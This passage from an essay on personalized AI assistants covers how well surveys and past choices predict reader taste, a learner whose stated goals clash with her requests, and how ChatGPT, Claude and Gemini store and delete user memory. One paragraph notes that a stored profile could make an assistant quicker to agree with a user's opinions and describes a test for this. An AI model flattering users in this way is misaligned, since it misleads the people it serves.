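In *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) collected far more choices from each person. Their 60 participants first answered a survey about how much and why they read, which genres they like, and how much they value qualities such as rich characters or an original style. Each then made 100 choices between two 150-word excerpts, taken from novels, poems, online stories and texts by language models. Readers who judged the same pairs agreed only slightly more often than chance, so there was plenty of individual taste to predict.

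The table shows how often different methods predicted a reader's choices. A guess would be right half the time.

| Information about the reader | Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Survey answers and demographics | Prompted model | 61.4% |
| Written profile based on 90 choices | Prompted model | 61.4% |
| Survey answers, demographics and profile | Prompted model | 61.3% |
| 90 choices | Logistic regression | 62.4% |
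| 90 choices | Fine-tuned model | 75.8% |

On these figures, a survey did as well as a summary of 90 choices, and combining them added nothing. Chung and colleagues conclude that stated preferences were of limited use, mainly because the fine-tuned model did much better. But they evaluated that model on the test items after each of ten rounds of training and reported the best result. They probably picked the best round separately for each test, which could raise the score a great deal because each test had only about ten items. Someone who guessed on ten items and kept the best of ten independent attempts would average 74%. Successive rounds of training are much more alike than independent guesses, so the real inflation is smaller, but nobody can tell how far below 75.8% the score would be without it. Logistic regression had no such advantage, and it scored only one point higher than the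 survey.

It is also unclear how much the survey improved the predictions. A language model with no information about the readers could predict the majority's choice about as well as the best trained model, which was right 67.7% of the time. Chung and colleagues didn't run this comparison for individual readers, but a rough calculation based on how often readers agreed suggests that the model without reader information would predict an individual's choices correctly about 60% of the time. The survey may therefore have improved accuracy by only a percentage point or two over predictions based on general taste.

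Their findings about readers' tastes resemble the result for length in PRISM. They used a language model to rate the excerpts on 13 qualities and grouped readers by the qualities they favoured. One group of nine leaned towards suspense, and all nine had listed crime, mystery or thrillers among their genres. Another group clearly preferred excerpts that reveal character through dialogue. The survey had no question about dialogue, so these readers could only have mentioned it if they thought of it themselves.

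When a system has few recorded choices from a user, it could also use the choices of similar people. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) estimated how much weight individual readers gave to various features of stories, and found that general readers mostly fell into one cluster and literary experts into another. But the two groups came from different datasets, so the clusters may partly reflect which texts each group had read. In PRISM, adding demographics made predictions worse. Knowing that a user is an expert in the subject may be more useful than knowing their age.

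### When words and choices conflict

Suppose Irena, now on her bookkeeping course, tells the assistant she wants to understand the subject and asks it to guide her with questions instead of solving the exercises. Over the next month, she asks outright for the answer in 17 of 20 exercises. When the assistant offers two replies, she picks the one with the finished solution. A summary based on her statement would read "wants to work through exercises herself", while one based on her behaviour would read "prefers complete solutions". The generator would guide her through the next exercise with questions if given the first summary, and solve it for her if given the second.

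Accuracy tests can't show which summary is better, because they treat users' choices as the correct answers. The summary of Irena's behaviour predicts her next choice, so it would score higher on any such test, and POPI's reward would train a summarizer to write it. Whether an assistant should act on that summary depends on what personalization is for.

One reason to follow what Irena says she wants is that she set her goal with the whole course in view, whereas she asks for the answers late in the evening with an exercise due. The harm from not practising appears at the exam, long after she has rated the reply, so her rating can't reflect it. Ziems and colleagues name over-reliance and the loss of skills among the risks of language models that researchers still need to understand, and a tutor that learns only from ratings could increase both. It could also make its own summary come true,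 because the more solutions it provides, the less Irena practises and the more she needs the next one.

The case for following Irena's choices is that her statement took little effort to make. People like to describe themselves as keen learners, and she made the request before she had experienced being questioned about every exercise. She may have since found that she learns more from studying a worked solution, or she may already understand the material and only want to check her result. Refusing an adult's plain request because of something she said a month ago is paternalistic. On this view, "Give me the answer" is also a statement, so Irena's newer statements conflict with her earlier one, and they are more specific and far more numerous.

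Nisbett and Wilson's studies show that people can be wrong about what caused a judgment. Irena's original statement expressed a goal, so the studies weaken it less than they might seem to. Her seventeen requests for solutions don't show that she has stopped wanting to understand bookkeeping. But she also claimed that guiding questions would help her learn, and she could easily be wrong about that. Her ratings wouldn't reveal the mistake, so the relevant evidence is whether she can solve the next exercise alone.

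It therefore seems best to take goals from what users say and to treat methods as open to evidence. The assistant should provide a solution when Irena asks for one, but her requests shouldn't erase the goal from the summary. After several weeks of this pattern, it should ask her about it. Until then, the summary could read:

> The user is taking a bookkeeping course and says she wants to understand the subject. She usually asks for complete solutions. Provide them when she asks, and explain the most important step.

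An assistant that gives in every time would fail a learner who wanted it to hold firm, as someone might want a friend to hide their cigarettes. But the learner can ask it in advance to withhold solutions even if she later demands them. The case for following that instruction is much stronger because she has anticipated the conflict and said how to resolve it, as long as she can find the instruction later and cancel it.

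## What deployed assistants store and what users can read and change

Irena can cancel an old instruction only if she can find it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all have settings pages for this purpose. But each assistant keeps information about her in more than one place, and the page she reads may not show everything that affects the answers.

### Instructions, saved memories and profiles

All three assistants accept written instructions. In ChatGPT these are custom instructions, which OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* distinguishes from what the assistant picks up across conversations. Claude has account-wide instructions, instructions for individual projects, and styles, according to Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features*. Gemini has saved info. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives examples that include a request for vegetarian recipes and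 a reminder that the user doesn't own a car.

The assistants also write their own notes about the user. When ChatGPT's memory launched in 2024, it saved a fact mainly when the user gave a clear cue, such as asking it to remember a trip. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process, introduced in 2025, that also draws information from past chats. The 2026 version keeps a broad picture of the user and updates it over time, so a note about a planned trip to Singapore later changes to say that the trip has happened.

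Claude used to summarize a user's chats every 24 hours. It now saves a list of separate topics during the conversation, whether or not the user asks it to remember something, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

Gemini builds a profile from past chats, a feature that 9to5Google reports was previously called "Past Gemini chats". With the user's permission, Gemini also draws on Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search. Later in 2026 Google added a Memory summary page, which Engadget's *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you* describes as a categorized bulleted list in which users can rewrite or delete any line. In the United States the page requires a paid plan, and GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja zdradza, co o tobie wie. Teraz możesz edytować jej pamięć* reports that Google doesn't yet offer it in the European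 Economic Area, the United Kingdom, Switzerland or Nigeria.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the user | Custom instructions | Account and project instructions | Saved info |
| Written by the assistant | Memory summary, saved memories | Topics | Memory summary |
| Sources besides chats | Files, connected apps | Cowork tasks run in the cloud | Connected Google apps |
| How the user changes it | Correct or dismiss parts of the summary, delete saved memories | Edit or delete each topic | Edit or delete each line |

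The second row can mix what users said with what the assistant inferred. ChatGPT can save a detail nobody asked it to save, and Claude lists what it saved by itself together with what the user told it to remember. Even a plain statement may need interpreting. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the example of a user who once said they like Thai food. ChatGPT may take this into account when they later ask what to have for lunch, which means inferring that the preference still applies.

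The choice between a list and a summary affects people who want the assistant to keep their exact wording. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user complains that the switch to a summary disrupted a list they used to configure ChatGPT. One complaint doesn't show how common the problem is, but a system that keeps rewriting a summary can easily reword or drop a rule the user meant literally. Custom instructions are a safer place for such a rule.

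### What the settings pages leave out

OpenAI says ChatGPT's memory summary may omit less relevant details, details that don't suit a summary, and details from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually. Under some answers, ChatGPT lists the chats, memories, files or emails that contributed, but this list may also be incomplete. Gemini similarly labels answers that use saved info, though Google warns that the label can appear by mistake. Asking Gemini directly may not produce a full account either. According to *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), a Google paper on the system's design and known faults, Gemini may fail to retrieve some of the relevant information.

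Anthropic goes further and promises that the list of topics contains everything Claude remembers. Claude can also search old chats, but the search appears in the conversation, with links to the chats it found. Still, Irena can't tell from the list which topics influenced a particular answer.

In POPI, the generator receives personal information only through the summary, so anyone who reads the summary sees all of that information. ChatGPT's memory summary describes a larger store, and an answer may depend on stored information that the summary omits. Research on written summaries therefore doesn't show how much control people have over a product with a similar-looking summary page.

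### Removing a fact from every place that holds it

Suppose Irena once told ChatGPT which bank refused her a loan, and now wants that information removed. She has to delete both the chat where she mentioned it and any saved memory of it, because deleting the chat alone may leave the saved memory in place. She also has to check the memory summary, archived chats, files and connected apps. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to the bank less often but doesn't delete the source. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days.

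If Gemini found a fact in a connected app, Google tells users who want it removed to delete every chat that contains it and disconnect the app, because either source could supply the fact again. Claude keeps topics after the user deletes the chat they came from, so Irena would have to delete both the topic and the chat.

Turning memory off is different from erasing it. In ChatGPT and Gemini, turning memory off leaves past chats in place. Claude lets users either pause memory or permanently delete all of it. If an employer turns off Claude's memory for the whole organization, existing entries stay in storage, and employees can't view or delete them in the settings until the employer turns memory back on.

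A deleted preference can also return if the evidence for it remains. If Irena deletes "dislikes financial terms" but keeps the chat in which she said she is no accountant, an assistant that draws on old chats could infer the dislike again. Replacing the line with "financial terms are fine" may work better, because it gives the assistant a newer statement to weigh against what she said in the old chat.

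### Four properties of an interpretable summary

People often prefer text to embeddings because text is easier to interpret. "Easier to interpret" covers four properties, and a summary can have only some of them.

| Property | Irena's summary lacks it if |
|---|---|
| She can read it | It contains strings that steer the model but mean nothing to her |
| It describes her correctly | It lists a dislike of financial terms that she doesn't have |
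| It drives the output | The generator ignores the line about concrete examples |
| Edits work as intended | She deletes the line about financial terms and the answers still avoid them |

Chen and colleagues tested the first property in POPI. The 50,000 most frequent words in a corpus of American English covered 99.8% of the tokens in the trained summaries, compared with 98.8% of those in the Brown Corpus, a standard collection of English texts. The summaries also contained no symbol-heavy tokens and none with a letter repeated three or more times, which could be signs of nonsense that happens to steer the model.

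This is good evidence that people can read the summaries, but it doesn't establish any of the other properties. The Roleplay summary that described an assistant instead of the user would probably pass the same check. So would a private code that uses "banana" to mean technical detail, since "banana" is a common word.

### Does the summary describe the user correctly?

The best evidence on accuracy comes from simulated users, whose true preferences are known. PROSE's descriptions, for example, improved the writing even though they were not very accurate. Most PRISM participants still agreed with their statements two years later, but they had written the statements themselves.

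The evidence for products is mostly anecdotal. In TechRadar's *I checked Gemini's new Memory summary*, a reviewer found that Gemini had confused some of his interests with experiments he had run on it, though he thought the overall picture was remarkably clear. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini, il riepilogo della memoria rivela troppo* describes a summary that still included a project for a climbing club that had closed. Neither article gives an error rate, which would require many users to mark each line of their own summaries as right or wrong.

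Google gives examples of the mistakes it wants to fix. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) describes a parent who appears in hundreds of photos at a golf course because their son plays. Gemini may wrongly infer that the parent loves golf. Venkatachary adds the case of someone who buys heavy metal tickets for a brother and then gets suggestions for similar concerts. In both cases the system records the behaviour correctly but infers the wrong reason for it, as a summarizer can do with a preference pair.

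Users can correct these errors easily, because they know whether they like golf. They may judge lines about style less reliably. Someone who believes they like brief answers might delete "prefers detailed answers" even though they consistently rate detailed answers higher. The summary would then predict their ratings less accurately, although it would fit their self-image better. A settings page could help by showing the evidence for such a line, for example that the user chose the longer answer in 14 of 18 comparisons.

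### Does it drive the output?

Feng and colleagues found that a model can recall a preference and still not act on it. POPI's trained summaries did change the answers, since judges preferred answers written with them to answers written without them. But those tests measure the effect of the whole summary, and a user who wants to edit one line needs to know how that line affects the answers.

A developer with access to the generator's probabilities could estimate this by removing one line k from the summary z:

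effect of line k = log π(y | x, z) − log π(y | x, z without k)

Suppose the generator assigns the explanation that uses the oven a log-probability of −120 given Irena's full summary, and −131 when the line about concrete examples is removed. The line's effect is 11, so it makes this response far more likely. If removing the line about pleasantries changes the log-probability by only 0.1, that line has almost no influence on this response, though it may influence a letter.

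The method can miss the effect of lines that overlap. "Has no accounting background" and "dislikes financial terms" both discourage jargon, so removing either one may change little while removing both changes a lot. A thorough test would therefore also remove groups of lines, which would take many requests.

Users of the products can run a cruder version. Gemini can regenerate an answer without personalization, Claude can start a chat with memory off, and ChatGPT has unpersonalized temporary chats. Irena could ask about depreciation with and without personalization and compare the answers. However, two answers to the same question often differ by chance, so she would need to repeat the comparison several times, and she would still learn only the overall effect of personalization.

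Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's own results for memory as a whole. ChatGPT's score for following preferences rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026, and its score for recalling facts rose from 67.9% to 82.8%. OpenAI chose the test cases. The scores measure ChatGPT's answers and don't show whether the summary on the settings page is accurate or whether the answers depended on it.

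### Do edits have the intended effect?

Several experiments with simulated users come close to testing this, because they replaced an inferred description with the correct one. In PRELUDE, replacing CIPHER's description with the true preference reduced the remaining editing by about four fifths for both summaries and emails. In PLUME, supplying the true preference raised the score well above PROSE's. Correcting the text can therefore greatly improve the output when the text is the generator's main source of information about the user.

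These experiments replaced the whole description with the exact text that guided the simulated user. A real person usually changes a line or two, and may not word the change well. PRISM-X came close to testing such edits with people, since nearly half the participants changed their 2023 statements. But they did so at the end of the experiment, so they never compared answers based on the old and new versions.

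An edit can fail even if the generator uses every line of the summary. When Irena deletes the sentence about financial terms, the sentence about her lack of accounting background remains, and the generator may keep avoiding the terms because of it. In a product, old chats can have the same effect. Venkatachary lists overlooked corrections among Gemini's known problems. In one example, a user tells Gemini that they don't usually eat steak, and a week later it recommends a steakhouse. He adds that this happens more often with ambiguous prompts, but doesn't give a rate. OpenAI and Anthropic describe how to edit memory but don't report how often an edit has the intended effect.

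### Preferences applied too widely

An accurate summary that influences answers can still make them worse. Venkatachary calls Gemini's tendency to rely too heavily on one fact about a user "tunnel vision". Gemini may plan a trip to Australia around coffee shops because the user likes them, or consider only running socks when asked which socks to buy because the user has a marathon coming up.

OpenAI's score for following preferences has the same gap as PrefEval, since it doesn't show whether ChatGPT leaves memory out where it is irrelevant.

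A stored profile could also make an assistant more likely to agree with the user's opinions, although the increase in sycophancy that Kirk and colleagues measured came from fine-tuning. If Irena's profile records that she thinks her supplier overcharges her, the assistant may be quicker to agree when she asks whether a new price is fair. A developer could test for this by asking the same question with and without the recorded opinion and counting how often the verdict changes. A preference for short answers should affect only the length of the verdict.

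### Stereotypes without a line to delete

A profile can also lead an assistant to treat someone as a typical member of a group. The earlier experiments give little reason to accept this risk for better answers. In PRISM, adding demographics and experience with AI made predictions of people's choices slightly worse. In PRISM-X, the prompts that included demographic details didn't clearly improve a small model's answers. Some details, such as a user's level of education, may still help with particular requests. Neither result shows how often models stereotype users.

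If an assistant writes "wants simple language" in Irena's summary because she owns a bakery, she can find the line and delete it. But the generator can apply the same stereotype when it answers, based only on the true statement that she owns a bakery, and then she has no false line to correct. A developer could test for this by changing only the occupation in the summary and checking whether the explanation becomes simpler or more technical.

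### Private facts in readable form

A written summary is easy for its owner to check, but anyone else who obtains it can understand it just as easily. Anthropic gives users a prompt for collecting what another assistant has stored about them and importing it into Claude. This makes switching products easier, but it puts much of a person's profile into a single message. A method like POPI that uses an outside company's generator sends the summary to that company with every request.

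ChatGPT may also use remembered details in web searches, for example by adding a dietary preference to a search for restaurants. If users of personal accounts leave a particular setting on, OpenAI may train models on their chats and remembered information. Venkatachary says that Google trains on prompts, responses, and the summaries, excerpts and inferences that Gemini used to produce those responses, but not directly on a user's Gmail inbox or photo library. Woodward says that Google filters or obscures personal data before training.

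Summaries can also include information about other people. TecnoAndroid points out that someone who asks an assistant for birthday present ideas for a sister hasn't obtained the sister's consent to a record of her tastes. The sister can't delete that record herself because she doesn't have access to the user's settings.

Some assistants keep certain facts out of memory. By default, Claude doesn't store information about sensitive topics such as health, religion and politics, and it never stores government ID numbers, criminal history, financial account numbers or immigration status. Gemini is meant to avoid making assumptions about a user's health unless the user raises the subject. ChatGPT's memory can contain sensitive information if the user has shared it.

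Leaving out sensitive facts can make an assistant less useful. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a gluten allergy, which is health information but essential for suggesting recipes. Users who want Claude to remember it have to turn on sensitive topics. Under a finer rule, Claude could store "suggest only gluten-free recipes" without recording a diagnosis, although a reader could still guess the reason. Fixed categories also miss some private facts. Irena may feel that her home address or a quarrel with her sister is more private than her politics.

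A summarizer on the user's own device could keep the raw signals private, and the device could send only the summary lines relevant to a request. POPI's summarizer, with three billion parameters, is small enough for many laptops. This setup would protect signals that never leave the device, such as edits made in a local word processor. It would do less for chats with a cloud assistant, since the provider already receives those, and it wouldn't hide the summary from a generator in the cloud. By contrast, Cowork, Anthropic's tool for delegating tasks, currently uses Claude's memory when it runs in the cloud but not when it runs on the user's computer.

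### Old entries, expiry dates and permission

OpenAI says it replaced saved memories with a summary that updates automatically, partly because saved memories go out of date. ChatGPT's score on OpenAI's own test of answers that depend on the passage of time rose from 52.2% to 75.1%, according to Windows Report. An entry is easiest to update when it contains a date, as a planned trip does. A change the user never mentions is much harder to detect. Venkatachary gives the example of an assistant suggesting an anniversary dinner to someone who has separated from their partner.

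An expiry date lets an assistant remove old entries without detecting whether the user's circumstances have changed. Some organizations set a limit on how long Claude keeps chats, and in the new version of Claude this limit also applies to members' memory outside projects. Claude deletes an entry that hasn't been updated for longer than the limit. This works well for a project that has ended but badly for an allergy, which a user may mention only once and still have when the entry is deleted.

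Different kinds of preference could therefore have different expiry dates. In their survey of personalized agents, Xu and colleagues distinguish preferences about communication and reasoning, which are often stable across tasks, from preferences about topics, which vary more with context. PRISM participants still agreed with their statements after two years, which also suggests that a short limit would delete many instructions people still want. When an entry expires, an assistant could ask the user whether it is still correct instead of deleting it.

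An assistant could also ask before saving an entry. Claude does something similar for sensitive topics. The first time it declines to save a sensitive entry, it shows a notice that lets the user turn on saving for these topics. If the user does, Claude tells them each time it saves a sensitive entry, so they can review the entry but don't approve it beforehand.

Asking users to confirm every detail would tire them, and they may start approving entries without reading them. Participants in PRISM-X preferred giving information deliberately to having a system infer it, so inferred entries seem the best ones to ask about. Irena said she owns a bakery, so the assistant need not confirm that. Before adding its inference that she dislikes financial terms, it could ask, "Should I avoid financial terms, or use them and explain them?"
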